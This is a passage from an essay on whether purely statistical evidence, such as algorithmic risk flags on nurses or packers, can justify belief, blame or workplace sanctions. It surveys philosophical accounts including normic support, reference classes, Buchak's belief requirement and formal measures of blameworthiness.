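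Gardiner replies that few crimes fit this argument. If nobody attacks Williams on the way home, there will be no investigation and no suspects, so a potential attacker still has a reason not to attack. Enoch and Fisher accept that statistics should be admissible where nobody else would have committed the offence, as in spousal abuse. Gardiner points out that this describes most crimes, so the argument defends statistical evidence in nearly every case. Chiao adds that the argument's strength depends on how much statistical verdicts weaken deterrence and how much deterrence contributes to obedience, both of which are unknown.

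The incentive argument works better in a workplace than in a criminal court. Software that scores every nurse every night can start an investigation without a crime, and a rule that flags the top 2% of transactions will always produce suspects. But Gardiner's last objection applies at work too. If a hospital suspends an honest nurse because of her contract, she has a complaint of her own, separate from the policy's effect on her colleagues' incentives.

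### Would innocence need explaining?

The philosopher Martin Smith proposes a different test, normic support. Evidence normically supports a claim if the evidence being true and the claim false would need more explanation than both being true. Silva's *Legal Standards of Proof* illustrates this with a table that looks red. If the table turns out to be white, we expect an explanation such as red lighting or tinted glasses, and "sometimes tables just look red" isn't enough. But if a lottery ticket wins, no special explanation is needed, however long the odds were.

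This test avoids the problem with false beliefs, because misleading evidence can still provide normic support. It also distinguishes between the two nurses. If Joan is honest, her contract and shift need no explanation, and late disposals are common at night, whereas if Ruth is honest, we still have to explain what happened to the vial.

How much that question matters depends on the hospital. Bluesight's data contained about 10,000 mismatched transactions for every confirmed case of diversion. If miscounts happen every day, another is hardly abnormal, and Ruth's innocence may need no special explanation. It is hard to see how a manager could judge what is normal on a ward without asking how often it happens, even though Smith insists that normality is not the same as frequency.

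Enoch and colleagues doubt that the law should care whether a mistake calls for explanation, since the victim is harmed equally either way. Gardiner answers that a court wrongs an innocent person if all it can say afterwards is "you win some you lose some". Chiao finds this mysterious, arguing that a wrongful conviction is wrong because the defendant is innocent, and that nobody would award a wrongly jailed person smaller damages because the evidence came from a mistaken eyewitness rather than a reliable statistic. Chiao seems right about the size of the harm. Gardiner could still say that the court owes people some effort to tell them apart from others in their group, but that claim concerns fair treatment and does not show that statistical evidence is weaker.

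Another difficulty is that group evidence sometimes provides normic support. Silva adapts an example of Blome-Tillmann's in which photographs show Luis at a bullfight where only 300 of 1,000 spectators paid. His relatives have protested at almost every bullfight for 15 years. Security guards recognise them all and turn them away, but the relatives usually find another way in. If Luis paid, someone would have to explain how he got past the guards. So the evidence normically supports the claim that he gatecrashed, but Silva thinks it would be wrong to hold him liable because of what his family does.

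Silva solves this by requiring normic support that comes from the person's own dispositions, in particular the disposition to do what one has chosen to do. If you have seen your mother lock her car thousands of times, you can conclude that she locked it today, and if she didn't, something must have distracted her. A worker's own record can therefore count, but only if the pattern is very regular. Lee pads 34% of his boxes thinly, so a well-padded box from him needs no explanation, and so his record does not normically support the claim that he packed the vase badly.

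### A risk score and a DNA match

Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, apply Smith's test to two programs that American courts have used. One of them, COMPAS, estimates how likely an offender is to reoffend. In *State v. Loomis*, a judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, partly because of a high COMPAS score. The court that heard his appeal acknowledged that the program compares an offender with a similar group and does not predict the individual's own likelihood of reoffending, but noted that the sentencing judge also had other information.

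Schmidt and colleagues conclude that such scores are bare statistics, because nothing would need explaining if a person with a high score never offended again. They contrast such a score with the testimony of a mother who has watched her son take harder drugs and get into more and more trouble with the law. If he suddenly stopped, we would want to know why. The contrast is less sharp than they suggest, because COMPAS uses 137 pieces of information, including the offender's criminal record, and a program could in principle record a downward spiral too. Schmidt and colleagues accept that software might provide individualised predictions and say only that existing systems do not.

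Schmidt and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA. A DNA database search led police to suspect Martell Chubbs of a 1977 murder. A laboratory had put the chance of a random match at 1 in 10,000 for a Black person. TrueAllele calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times as likely if the DNA came from Chubbs as if it came from an unrelated Black person. Taking California's roughly 800,000 Black men at the time as the possible sources, Schmidt and colleagues get a probability above 99.9999999999% that the DNA was his. With the laboratory's figure, the same calculation gives only about 1%, because we would expect about 80 of those men to match by chance. Schmidt and colleagues set this discrepancy aside and assume that the software was right.

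Even so, a coincidental match would be astonishing but would need no special explanation, so by Smith's test the DNA seems to be bare statistics too. Schmidt and colleagues argue that the DNA passes, because the best explanation of some evidence always has normic support. If Chubbs left the DNA, one chain of events explains the match. If he didn't, a second man has the same profile, and the match is a coincidence between two unconnected chains of events. Critics may reply that unlikely things do happen, and that the two stories differ only in probability, not in how they explain the match. Schmidt and colleagues answer that the stories also differ in their causes, and that scientists routinely infer a common cause from coincidences too improbable to be chance.

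By this reasoning, a trace found at work provides normic support for a suspicion if the suspected conduct is the best explanation of the trace. Ruth's missing vial may not meet that condition yet, because a miscount would be neither complicated nor much of a coincidence. Theft becomes the best explanation only after somebody has recounted the vials and checked who else had access to them.

### Knowing, and ruling out the alternatives

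Several philosophers hold that a verdict requires knowledge, or something close to it. *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence* (Ross 2021) describes two versions of this view. Clayton Littlejohn argues that courts should punish only people whom it is reasonable to believe guilty, and that we should judge reasonableness against the standard of acquiring knowledge. Blome-Tillmann accepts that courts can't always have knowledge and asks instead how probable it is that they have it. On his account, a manager who is 90% sure of a theft from group rates alone has no chance of knowing about it, because such rates never yield knowledge, but a manager with a witness who is right 70% of the time may have nearly a 70% chance of knowing.

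Blome-Tillmann's version allows for honest mistakes, since it can be probable that a court knows something even if the court turns out to be wrong. But it assumes that statistics alone can't give knowledge, which is close to what we wanted explained. Sarah Moss, who also defends a knowledge standard, explains more by arguing that when we form a belief about a person, we should consider the possibility that they are an exception. Chiao objects that this moral rule is more controversial than the intuition it is meant to support, and that it is unclear whether a statistic about blue buses concerns a person at all.

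In *The Reasonable and the Relevant* (2019), Gardiner explains standards of proof in terms of relevant alternatives. Evidence proves a claim if it rules out the relevant ways the claim could be false, and a stricter standard makes more remote possibilities relevant. Joan's manager would have to rule out a patient in crisis and a shortage of witnesses, perhaps by checking the charts and the rota. Before dismissing her, the manager might also have to rule out that somebody else used her password. Joan's contract and shift don't rule out any of these possibilities.

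Unlike the other accounts, this one gives a manager a list of things to check. But it is hard to say what makes an alternative relevant. If an alternative is relevant because it is probable enough, the account starts to look like a probability threshold again. Otherwise, we need some other rule for leaving out far-fetched possibilities.

### Evidence less specific than the accusation

Di Bello argues in *When Statistical Evidence Is not Specific Enough* that statistical evidence can be less specific than the prosecution's account, which describes what the person did as well as asserting guilt. Di Bello moves the prison yard example to a factory where 99 of 100 workers kill a guard. The evidence makes it 99% likely that a given worker took part "by doing something or other", but leaves open whether he held the guard, threw a punch or caused the death. Eyewitness testimony can have the same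 problem, as when a witness saw a man running near a robbery.

Evidence can also be specific about the person but not about the event. A dress disappears from a shop that has had only two customers, Feira and Viara. When unsupervised, people like Feira steal on 99 visits out of 100 and people like Viara on one. Di Bello thinks we still shouldn't convict Feira, because the figures don't distinguish this visit from any other. This argument seems less convincing than in the factory case. The missing dress distinguishes this visit, and if exactly one of the two took it, the odds against Feira are 9,801 to 1. Suppose instead that a model with an almost perfect record predicts that a named man will rob a particular bank at 4.30 p.m., and someone robs it at that time. Di Bello accepts the consequences of the view here too, and sees no compelling reason not to convict the man on the prediction alone.

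A less specific accusation needs less specific evidence. Suppose a hospital assigns shifts and patients at random, rules out other explanations, and finds that far more patients die when one nurse is on duty. The figures can't show that the nurse killed any particular patient, but Di Bello thinks they could support the charge that the nurse exposed patients to a higher risk. Lee's damage rate could likewise support an accusation about his packing in general, but not one about the vase.

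Di Bello discusses only criminal trials, where the law limits what prosecutors can charge. But an employer that both writes the accusation and judges it can make the accusation vaguer until the statistics support it. Di Bello concedes that no formula determines how specific an accusation should be, so we can't tell from the account alone when an employer's accusation is too vague.

### One worker, many rates

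Joan is an agency nurse who works nights in intensive care and has ten years' service. Suppose that 3% of the hospital's agency nurses steal drugs but only 0.3% of its nurses with ten years' service do. If a late disposal at night multiplies the odds of theft by four, as in the earlier example, the probability that she stole is 11% if we start from the rate for agency nurses and about 1% if we start from the rate for nurses with ten years' service. Both rates are accurate. Philosophers call the choice between them the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the rates don't show which group to use.

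Using the narrowest group may not help, because perhaps only three other nurses share all of Joan's characteristics, too few to give a reliable rate. Kotsoglou (2022) adds in *The Specific Evidence Rule* that a class narrowed to one member is no longer a general class. Kotsoglou also gives the example of a court that relies on a group rate when the standard of proof is 95%. If 96% of a company's female employees suffered discrimination, every one of them can prove her case, including the 4% who suffered none, but if the figure is 94%, none of them can.

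The problem arose in the sentencing of Charles Shonubi, whom customs officers caught at New York's JFK airport with 427.4 grams of heroin on the last of eight smuggling trips. As Silva recounts, a statistician used records of other Nigerian smugglers caught at the airport to estimate how much Shonubi had carried on the first seven trips, and found a 99% chance that the total was at least 2,090.2 grams. The appeal court vacated the sentence because the evidence was not specific to him. Chiao notes that the trial court might equally have compared him with smugglers who worked as toll collectors, or with left-handed smugglers.

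Chiao doesn't think this discredits statistics, because every judge who follows precedent also has to decide which earlier cases are similar, and treating like cases alike is part of the rule of law. Kotsoglou thinks that mathematics can't settle whether to demand specific evidence, and that legal systems demand it for political reasons, because they value personal autonomy. Both could be right, since a court that can't avoid comparing people can still refuse to decide a case on the comparison alone.

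### Equally accurate models that disagree

Software that weighs all of a worker's characteristics at once doesn't solve the reference class problem, because different models can weigh them differently and be equally accurate. This is called predictive multiplicity. Suppose that the hospital trains a second model, which starts every withdrawal at 10 points and adds 45 for a missing vial and 10 each for a late disposal, night work and an agency contract. Ruth now scores 65 and is still flagged, while Joan scores 40 and no longer is.

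The hospital's test data might give it no reason to prefer either model. If each gets 950 of 1,000 past cases right, they can still disagree about as many as 100 people, because each may be wrong about a different 50. Marx, Calmon and Ustun measured such disagreement in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), using a well-known set of records on American defendants to predict reoffending. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave the opposite prediction for more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which of the similarly accurate models was used.

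Joan could reasonably object that she was flagged only because the hospital happened to pick the first model. The hospital can check this by training many models of similar accuracy and seeing whether they all flag her. If they do, that would answer her objection but wouldn't show that the flag was correct, because models trained on the same faulty labels tend to make the same mistakes.

### The view that statistics lack nothing

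Some philosophers deny that statistical evidence has any general defect. Ross notes that Irish judges, like the American judges who allowed convictions on a cold hit, have accepted that a DNA match can be enough to convict. In the Irish case, *Wilson v DPP*, the chance that a random stranger would match was one in a billion.

Ross argues that theories of what individuals should believe are a poor guide to what courts should do. Suppose you find a file with DNA evidence that makes it 99.9999% likely that your new neighbour is a serial killer. Perhaps you shouldn't believe outright that he is, but you can hedge by not asking him to babysit and not going hiking with him. A court can't hedge, because it must either convict him or let him go. Even if statistics can justify only the belief that he is *probably* guilty, it doesn't follow that the court should treat him as innocent.

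Ross thinks statistics make us uneasy because they make the possibility of error obvious, while a witness's vivid story hides it. Ross still accepts that statistics are sometimes not enough. Acquitting in the prison-yard case might preserve public confidence and do little harm, because such cases are rare, but acquitting every rapist whom only DNA can identify would do far more harm. Ross also rejects some statistics on moral grounds. Even if women committed 99.9% of thefts of games consoles, a court shouldn't convict a woman because of that figure, since repeated use of such figures would oppress a group.

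This argument gives employers less support than it gives courts. A manager can hedge much as the neighbour can, by recounting the vials, asking for a second witness or watching the next few disposals. The hospital's position resembles a court's only when it has to decide whether to dismiss Ruth.

Chiao accepts that evidence should track the truth but thinks we should measure this over many cases. Enoch and colleagues define sensitivity by what would have happened in one case, whereas a method's error rates show how well it separates guilty from innocent people in the long run. In the prison yard, convicting everyone would produce one wrong verdict and acquitting everyone would produce 99. Which is better depends on how much worse a false conviction is than a false acquittal. Judged by error rates, statistics can track the truth better than witnesses do.

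Under Chiao's approach, it also matters which people the method has to sort. The rule "anyone in the yard is guilty" clears nobody if we already know that the culprits were in the yard. If all 9,900 people in the nearby town were also suspects, the same rule would clear all of them and wrongly accuse only the innocent prisoner. A hospital can likewise make its software look impressive by counting all the honest staff whom nobody would have suspected.

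Sceptics who hold that all evidence is ultimately statistical can point to judges as well as witnesses. A judge who denies bail because of a defendant's drug use, job history and manner in court relies on generalisations, as a risk model does, but nobody has tested the judge's generalisations. Di Bello replies that using statistics to measure how far to trust a witness's account differs from having only statistics as evidence of what happened. That difference is real, but it concerns how much detail the evidence provides, and a sceptic can accept it without agreeing that the probabilities count for less.

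People may also be uneasy because they doubt that 99% is the final figure. Di Bello describes lawyers who find the puzzle artificial, because real police would question the workers and examine the scene before charging one at random. We can stipulate the figure in a thought experiment, but in a hospital the share of flagged nurses who are thieves could be 4% or 81%, depending on which base rate one believes. A sceptic who trusts only good numbers would therefore also refuse to accuse a nurse on most current flags.

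### Scores built from traces of conduct

The accounts disagree more about the thought experiments than about Ruth. Suppose the software flags her because of the missing vial, and the manager has no other evidence.

| Account | If Ruth stole the vial | If somebody miscounted |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The belief that she stole passes | It fails, because it is false |
| Normic support | It passes, unless miscounts are normal | The same |
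| Knowledge | It may pass, once the manager has ruled out a miscount | It fails, because it is false |
| Relevant alternatives | It fails until the manager has ruled out a miscount | The same |
| Specificity | The evidence concerns a particular vial and time, so it probably passes | The same |
| Long-run accuracy (Chiao) | It depends on how often such flags are wrong | The same |

On almost every account, the manager should recount the vials. A recount could uncover an innocent explanation, rule out the most likely alternative to theft, and improve the odds that the accusation is true. There is nothing comparable to check in Joan's contract and shift.

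The right-hand column matters when the manager is careful and still reaches the wrong conclusion. As Ross notes, defenders of sensitivity or knowledge can respond by asking whether a *method* tends to produce beliefs that are sensitive or amount to knowledge, but they then have to say how strong that tendency must be. The answer would depend partly on error rates, which brings their view closer to Chiao's.

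The accounts still differ when evidence about a group is more accurate than evidence about the individual. Suppose 95% of flags based on contract and shift are correct, but only 70% of flags based on missing vials are. If only accuracy matters, the hospital should put more trust in the flags based on contract and shift. Most of the other accounts would still favour the flags based on missing vials, even though relying on them would mean accusing 30 honest nurses per hundred flags instead of five.

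## What blame requires beyond a high probability

Even a manager who is certain that Dana broke the lamp doesn't yet have a reason to blame her. Brink and Nelkin (2024) note in *The Nature and Significance of Blame* that we blame friends and acquaintances whose conduct or attitudes fall short of expectations. The manager can't use the probability that Dana broke something to determine what it was fair to expect of her.

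Suppose the lamp's box came open in the van because the tape gun at Dana's bench no longer presses the tape down. Dana caused the breakage, since the box would have held if she had used another gun. The depot is accountable for it, meaning it must explain the breakage to the customer and pay the refund even if nobody there did wrong. Dana is less accountable, but she packed the box and her manager can fairly ask her about it. She is blameworthy only if she should have sealed it differently. The person most to blame may be a supervisor who never touched the box but ignored three reports about the gun.

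### Four conditions

Accounts of blame differ, but most include some version of these conditions:

- Agency: the conduct was something the person did. A packer who faints and drops a box does not meet this condition.
- Control: the person could govern the conduct in the light of reasons.
- Knowledge: the person knew what they were doing and what might come of it, or should have known.
- A breached duty: the person fell below a standard that applied to them.

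Philosophers disagree most about control. *Generalisations, Causal Relationships, and Moral Responsibility* (Picinali, 2016) summarises two influential accounts. For Jay Wallace, control requires the power to grasp moral reasons and act on them. For John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, the action must come from a mechanism, roughly a set of attitudes and dispositions, that the person accepts as their own. The mechanism must also be one that would respond to at least some new reasons to act differently. If Dana would have checked the tape on hearing that her boxes were coming open, she probably had control on either account.

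Breaching a duty does not make someone blameworthy unless the other conditions are also met. *Blame and Wrongdoing* (2017) examines how people can break a norm blamelessly, for example when someone promises to pick up a friend from the airport but goes to the wrong one because the friend gave them the wrong name.

### When Dana's effect is real

In the original example, Dana's damage rate was high because of the glassware on her bench. Suppose instead that the depot assigns parcels randomly, and Dana damages 3% of hers while her colleagues damage 2% of theirs. Sending a parcel to Dana now does make it more likely to break. But only the parcels are assigned randomly. Dana still has her own bench, tools, target and training, and any of these could cause the extra breakages.

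| Source of the effect | How the depot could check | Condition in doubt | When Dana might still be at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty tape gun | Swap benches and see whether the higher rate stays with the bench | Knowledge | She saw that the tape wasn't holding and told nobody |
| Impossible pace | Lower her target for some weeks, chosen at random | Control | She rushed in order to finish early |
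| Poor training | Retrain her and see whether the rate falls | Knowledge | She skipped the session on fragile goods |
| Packing standard too thin for lamps | Compare her boxes with the written standard | Breached duty | She knew that lamps needed more and that she was free to add it |

The pace is the hardest of these to judge. If Dana's target is 60 parcels an hour and a lamp takes 90 seconds to pack safely, she can't pack a run of lamps properly and meet the target. She has some control because she can choose between speed and care, but either choice breaks one of the depot's rules. If the depot flags people for both slow packing and damage, it could flag her either way.

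If the rate follows Dana to another bench, the cause is not the tape gun. It could still be a gap in her training. The manager would have to watch her pack, or ask how she learned, to find out whether she is careless.

### Belief and confidence

Suppose the manager can't investigate and has only a probability, say 91%, that Dana was careless. Buchak argues in *Belief, Credence, and Norms* that such a probability can fail to justify blame, however high it is.

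You leave your phone in a seminar room, and when you return, somebody has stolen it. Only Jake and Barbara were in the room. You barely know either of them, but you know that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. Your credence (degree of confidence) that Jake did it should therefore be 10/11, or about 91%, and you should bet on him if you have to bet. But if you accused him, he could fairly object that your evidence is only about men in general. Suppose instead that men and women are equally likely to steal phones, and a witness who is right 90% of the time says she saw Jake take it. Your credence should then be slightly lower, but Buchak thinks you can now reasonably believe that he took it.

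The argument runs:

1. We should blame a person only if we believe (or know) that the person did wrong, and then in proportion to how serious the wrong was.
2. In at least some cases, statistical evidence justifies high confidence that a person did wrong without justifying the belief.
3. So in those cases we should not blame the person, however confident we are.

In support of the first premise, Buchak compares two accusations. If you are 99% sure that someone shoplifted a chocolate bar, and believe it, you feel slightly indignant. If you think there is a 20% chance that someone robbed a hungry orphan, you withhold your indignation rather than feel a fifth of what the crime deserves. Courts likewise ask the jury to decide whether the defendant is guilty, though they could instead give two years in prison when the jury is 90% sure and four when it is 95% sure.

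The phone cases support the second premise. Buchak suggests that the difference between them may be causal. A guilty look on Jake's face could justify belief, as the witness does, because stealing the phone would cause the look but would not cause him to be a man. Credences alone don't capture this difference, since a cause and a mere correlation can produce the same probabilities. You can therefore become more confident that Jake stole the phone while losing your grounds for believing it. This could happen if you learned that cold medicine explained his expression and also that men steal far more phones than you had thought.

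### Objections to Buchak

People do sometimes seem to blame in proportion to their confidence. You might be only mildly annoyed with a colleague who missed a meeting, because she may have an excuse. Buchak proposes comparing this attitude with your attitude to someone who was merely late and certainly had no excuse. If blame depended only on expected wrongdoing, the two attitudes could be the same. If you are more annoyed with the absent colleague but doubt whether you should be, you are blaming her on the basis of a belief you are unsure of.

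We might also replace the belief requirement with a rule that we blame someone when the expected good of blaming the guilty outweighs the expected harm of blaming the innocent. This would explain why we want to be surer before making a graver accusation. It doesn't explain the phone cases, where the stakes are identical but the less probable accusation is the acceptable one. A defender of the rule could say that wrongly blaming someone on statistics does extra harm, but a high enough probability would eventually outweigh that harm. Buchak holds that no probability justifies blame on statistics alone, even if 99.9% of the people in your group steal, but concedes that giving up this judgment might not be a radical change. Anyone who would convict on a DNA match alone may already have given it up.

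In Buchak's version of the two bus cases, confidence based on statistics is no more fragile than confidence based on a witness. The market share is 80% in one case, and the witness is right 75% of the time in the other. If a new and independent witness, also right 75% of the time, names a different company, the probability falls from 80% to 57% in the statistical case and from 75% to 50% in the witness case. The bus cases also help answer the worry that we hesitate over Jake only because it seems sexist to judge him as a man, since bus companies have no sex.

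In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, Ross considers cases where one of several companies clearly harmed someone but no evidence shows which. If courts refuse to rely on statistics, the victim may get nothing, and Ross argues that this can be a serious injustice. Buchak could accept that a company should pay in such a case, as long as paying does not imply blame, just as a depot refunds a customer without accusing a packer.

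Buchak's argument mostly takes our practice of blaming as given, so it does not fully explain why statistics should fail to support belief. Nelkin offers an explanation in *The lottery paradox, knowledge and rationality*. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, you can be 99.9% sure that any given ticket will lose. If that justified believing it, you could believe of every ticket that it will lose, while also knowing that one will win. Nelkin's solution to this puzzle is that it isn't rational to believe that any particular ticket will lose, because the evidence is only statistical. As Buchak explains, Nelkin and Thomson both object that such beliefs have no causal connection with the facts that would make them true.

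In *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, Douven summarises Nelkin as claiming that high statistical probability alone never entitles us to believe something. This claim is stronger than Buchak's second premise, which concerns only some cases. Nelkin returns to the subject in *Rational Belief and Statistical Evidence* (2021), a chapter on blame, bias and the law.

The same problem arises in the hospital as in the lottery. Suppose that 95 of 100 flagged nurses are thieves and the manager has no other evidence. If the manager believes of each nurse that she stole, those 100 beliefs can't all be true. But an investigator who has interviewed witnesses in 100 separate cases, and reached a careful verdict in each, should also expect to have made a few mistakes, so this can't be the whole problem with statistical evidence. Nelkin's view therefore seems to depend mainly on the causal connection,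 which means it faces the difficulty of saying which connections count.

Jackson, another philosopher, explores the idea that some evidence should affect our confidence more than our beliefs, and suggests that such evidence draws attention to the possibility of error. That may describe our unease, but it would be a poor rule for managers. The same score could be shown as "82% probability", which draws attention to the 18% chance of error, or as "high risk", which doesn't. Under that rule, software designers could make a flag seem to justify belief just by hiding the number. Jackson could answer that a careful manager would think of the 18% anyway.

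Quanbeck argues in *Belief, Blame, and Inquiry* that beliefs can wrong people but credences (degrees of confidence) can't, because belief has a special relationship to both inquiry and blame. A manager who believes that Dana was careless will no longer check the tape gun, and Dana may reasonably resent this even if she never receives a warning.

### From blame to loans and eye tests

The Merit Argument, which dates from 2023, extends Buchak's reasoning from blame to decisions about who receives a benefit or a burden:

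1. Some fact about a person makes them merit the benefit or burden, as having a full-time job might make an applicant merit a loan.
2. Whoever decides must be justified in believing that the fact holds.
3. Purely statistical evidence does not justify that belief.
4. Predictive algorithms supply only purely statistical evidence, because they place people in a group with similar features and report the group's rate.
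5. So nobody should allocate benefits or burdens on algorithmic predictions alone.

One of its examples is a clinic that screens people with diabetes for an eye disease that can blind them. Software scores a patient's retinal images at 2 out of 10, and the patient goes home for a year without seeing a specialist. Having the disease, rather than probably having it, makes someone merit the specialist's time, and the score does not settle whether this patient has it.

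The second premise needs more support than this. A patient's need doesn't depend on what the clinic knows, but it doesn't follow that the clinic must form a belief about each patient before acting. A clinic that wants to help as many sick people as possible might do best by following the odds. Enoch and colleagues make a similar point by asking which of two court systems you would choose for your children, one with better evidence by philosophers' standards or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They expect you to choose the second. According to the Merit Argument, a legitimate decision also needs the right kind of evidence, but gains in accuracy or efficiency can outweigh this consideration, and the argument's own defender finds a ban on the eye screening hard to accept.

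Buchak's examples suggest the extension goes too far. In one, a doctor must choose between two drugs, and the better choice depends on whether the patient has a condition that is common in the patient's ethnic or social group. Buchak thinks the doctor should use the group's rate. In another, a police officer at a checkpoint knows that drivers from some group are more often impaired. The officer should not stop more of them on that basis, because stopping them implies a judgment of their character, which the doctor's prescription does not. The eye screening resembles the doctor's decision. The screening also casts doubt on the fourth premise, since the disease damages the retina and so helps produce the image the software reads.

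The argument is stronger against some sanctions at work than against the eye screening. A hospital that formally warns a nurse for theft is claiming that she stole. She would deserve the warning because of past misconduct, so Buchak's condition on blame applies directly. The argument would rule out warning Joan on her score alone, most of which came from her agency contract and night shift. It has much less force against a warning to Ruth, because her missing vial is a possible trace of theft. It doesn't apply to a manager who uses the flag as a reason to look at other evidence and then bases the decision on all of it. It also doesn't clearly apply to sanctions that involve no claim of wrongdoing, such as ending a contract because of a forecast.

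### Can a predictable act be blameworthy?

Pundik's objection to group evidence in *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom* concerns freedom rather than belief. It starts from the claim that we can infer a person's conduct from a pattern only if some causal connection underlies the pattern. Otherwise the pattern might be an accident, like the near-perfect correlation between Maine's divorce rate and American margarine consumption. We don't need to know the cause, but we have to assume there is one.

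Pundik then imagines Stephen, who has blotches on his skin from radiation that also gives 80% of the people exposed to it an irresistible urge to attack others. After an assault, the prosecution offers the blotches as evidence that Stephen did it. If the radiation made him attack, he did not act freely and isn't to blame. If it didn't, he is no more likely than anyone else to have attacked, and the blotches are misleading. Either way, he argues, the blotches cannot help to show that Stephen is guilty. A high crime rate in a defendant's neighbourhood has the same defect, because it counts against the defendant only if living there causes crime. Bloodstained clothes don't have this defect, because the killing would have caused the stains.

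This gives a sensible result when the cause bypasses choice. If Dana's tape gun explains her damage rate, the fact that makes her breakages predictable also excuses her. But Stephen's irresistible urge seems a poor model for most conduct, since a nurse who steals because of debt still decides to steal.

Picinali, replying to an early version of the argument, makes this point in two ways. On accounts like Wallace's or Fischer and Ravizza's, people can be responsible even if earlier causes determined what they did and they weren't free to do otherwise, provided that they could understand and respond to reasons. Libertarians about free will hold that responsibility requires a choice that earlier causes left open. But even they can accept that a disease leads 95% of patients to act violently, if the disease is only part of the cause and each patient's own choice supplies the rest. The remaining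 cases, such as seizures, involve no choice, and Picinali notes that the law already excuses people in those cases without needing a theory of free will.

Pundik's later defence rests on a demanding view of freedom, in which a free act has no probability, so nobody could estimate its likelihood even with complete knowledge of the world. A man outside a bank, torn between robbing it and walking away, may choose freely, while someone who drinks coffee every morning is predictable and, in this sense, unfree. Pundik argues that this view, if true, would justify the criminal courts' suspicion of predictive evidence, but he doesn't try to prove that it is true.

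The defence also attacks the idea that background causes can raise the probability of an act without removing our freedom. Suppose that a marksman with a 90% chance of hitting a target holds back because a worse marksman, with a 50% chance, is about to fire. The worse marksman shoots and kills the target. That shot caused the death, although it lowered the probability of death from 90% to 50%. Pundik concludes that raising a probability is a poor test of what caused a particular event. That is right, but it doesn't rule out that poverty or debt can make a choice more likely without removing the person's freedom.

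The demanding view also has odd consequences. In *Can Self-Determined Actions Be Predictable?*, Pundik (2019) concludes that someone who could never torture an innocent person for $10 does not refuse freely and seems to deserve no praise for refusing. By the same reasoning, a packer at the depot who skimps on padding so regularly that the manager can predict it would be less free than one who does it once on a whim. Pundik can say that the first packer is to blame for acquiring the habit, but most people would also blame that packer for skimping on today's box.

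He separately claims that frequencies can't identify a cause until we compare them with the frequency of a rival cause. When Sally Clark stood trial in England for murdering her two babies, a prosecution expert put the chance of two unexplained natural deaths in a family like hers at 1 in 73 million. The expert had squared 1 in 8,543, as if the two deaths were independent. Even a correct figure would have meant little alone, because mothers very rarely murder two babies either. As an illustration, a statistician for the defence put the chance of two murders at 1 in 2 billion. On those numbers, two natural deaths would be about 27 times as likely. A court later quashed her conviction.

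Blame requires a contrast whatever we think about free will, and anyone who ignores this risks the prosecutor's fallacy. To judge whether Dana was careless, a manager needs to know how often packers are careless, how often tape guns fail, and how likely her record would be in each case.

### Measuring responsibility and blame

Computer scientists have tried to express some of the conditions for blame in formulas. In 2004, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern defined a cause's degree of responsibility as 1 ÷ (1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Suppose Dana's lamp fell out because the tape gun was faulty, but the carton also had a weak base, and either defect alone would have made the lamp fall. Using another gun would have saved the lamp only if the carton had also been sound. One other fact, the weak base,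 would have to change, so k is 1 and her use of the faulty gun has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

They define a person's degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility across the situations the person thought possible beforehand, weighted by how likely each seemed. Suppose that when Dana sealed the box, she thought there was a 10% chance the gun was faulty and assumed the carton was sound. If the gun was faulty, her use of it would be fully responsible for the breakage. If it worked, nothing would break. Her degree of blame is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0, or 0.1. It would be 1 if she had known the gun was faulty and 0 if she had never suspected it.

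Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018) added the cost of acting differently. For a given alternative,

blameworthiness = (p − q) × (N − c) ÷ N,

where p is the probability of harm, as the person saw it, from what they did, and q is the probability from the alternative. If the alternative was no safer, the result is zero. The extra cost of the alternative is c, and N is a number above any of the costs, which sets how far cost counts as an excuse. The person's blameworthiness is the highest value that any available alternative gives.

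Suppose Dana could have fetched a working gun from across the depot, but doing so would have made her miss her target. Let c be 6 and N be 10. She believed that the risk was 10% with her own gun and zero with the other, so her blameworthiness is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If her supervisor had told her that her gun was broken, p would be 1 and her blameworthiness would be 0.4. If there had been no other gun and no other way for her to reduce the risk, her blameworthiness would be zero.

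The depot's predictive model would give Dana a 3% damage rate in all three versions. It has no record of whether another gun was available, what Dana believed about hers, or how inconvenient it would have been to fetch another. The formulas don't supply these inputs either. Choosing N is a moral judgment about how much inconvenience the depot can expect a packer to accept to protect a lamp. An assessor can replace Dana's actual beliefs with the ones she should have had, so that she can't avoid blame just by never looking at her tape, but somebody then has to decide how often a packer with 60 parcels an hour should stop to look.

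## Which actions a flag can justify

A flag provides few of the facts needed to blame a worker, but a manager can respond to it in many ways without blaming anyone. The table lists actions roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Action | Does it express blame? | What the manager has to be right about |
|---|---|---|
| Checking records | No, if it is discreet | There may be something to find |
| Asking the worker | A question need not; an interrogation does | The worker may know what happened |
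| Retraining or reassigning | It need not | The worker's conduct affects the results |
| Suspending | It need not, on full pay during an inquiry | Harm could follow before the inquiry ends |
| Dismissing | Yes, if the stated reason is misconduct | The worker did it and was at fault |
| Reporting to a licensing board or the police | Reporting a loss need not; naming a culprit does | The worker broke a professional rule or the law |

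Hospitals already follow something like this order. At the hospitals Knight and colleagues studied, investigators compared the cabinet's records with patients' charts and interviewed the nurse only if the comparison looked bad. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has a response team that meets within 24 hours. According to *Drug Diversion Prevention* (Dillon, 2014), the team may recommend more monitoring, an interview or immediate intervention. Calling the police brings in skills the hospital lacks, but the hospital then loses control of the case. A report to a licensing board is also hard to take back. When FOX 9 looked at Minnesota's nursing board, the board had 575 open investigations, eight of them more than three years old.

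What an action expresses depends partly on how other people will reasonably understand it. A hospital can tell a suspended nurse that nobody has accused her of anything, but colleagues who see her escorted off the ward will probably assume she did something wrong.

A manager can reassign work without blaming anyone, but the decision still rests on the causal claim that reassignment would reduce damage. Dana's overall damage rate is high because she packs so much glass, and she breaks slightly less of it than her colleagues do. If the manager responded to the flag by giving her 800 fragile parcels to those colleagues, they would break about 40 at their recorded rate, compared with the 36 she broke.

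### How probable is probable enough?

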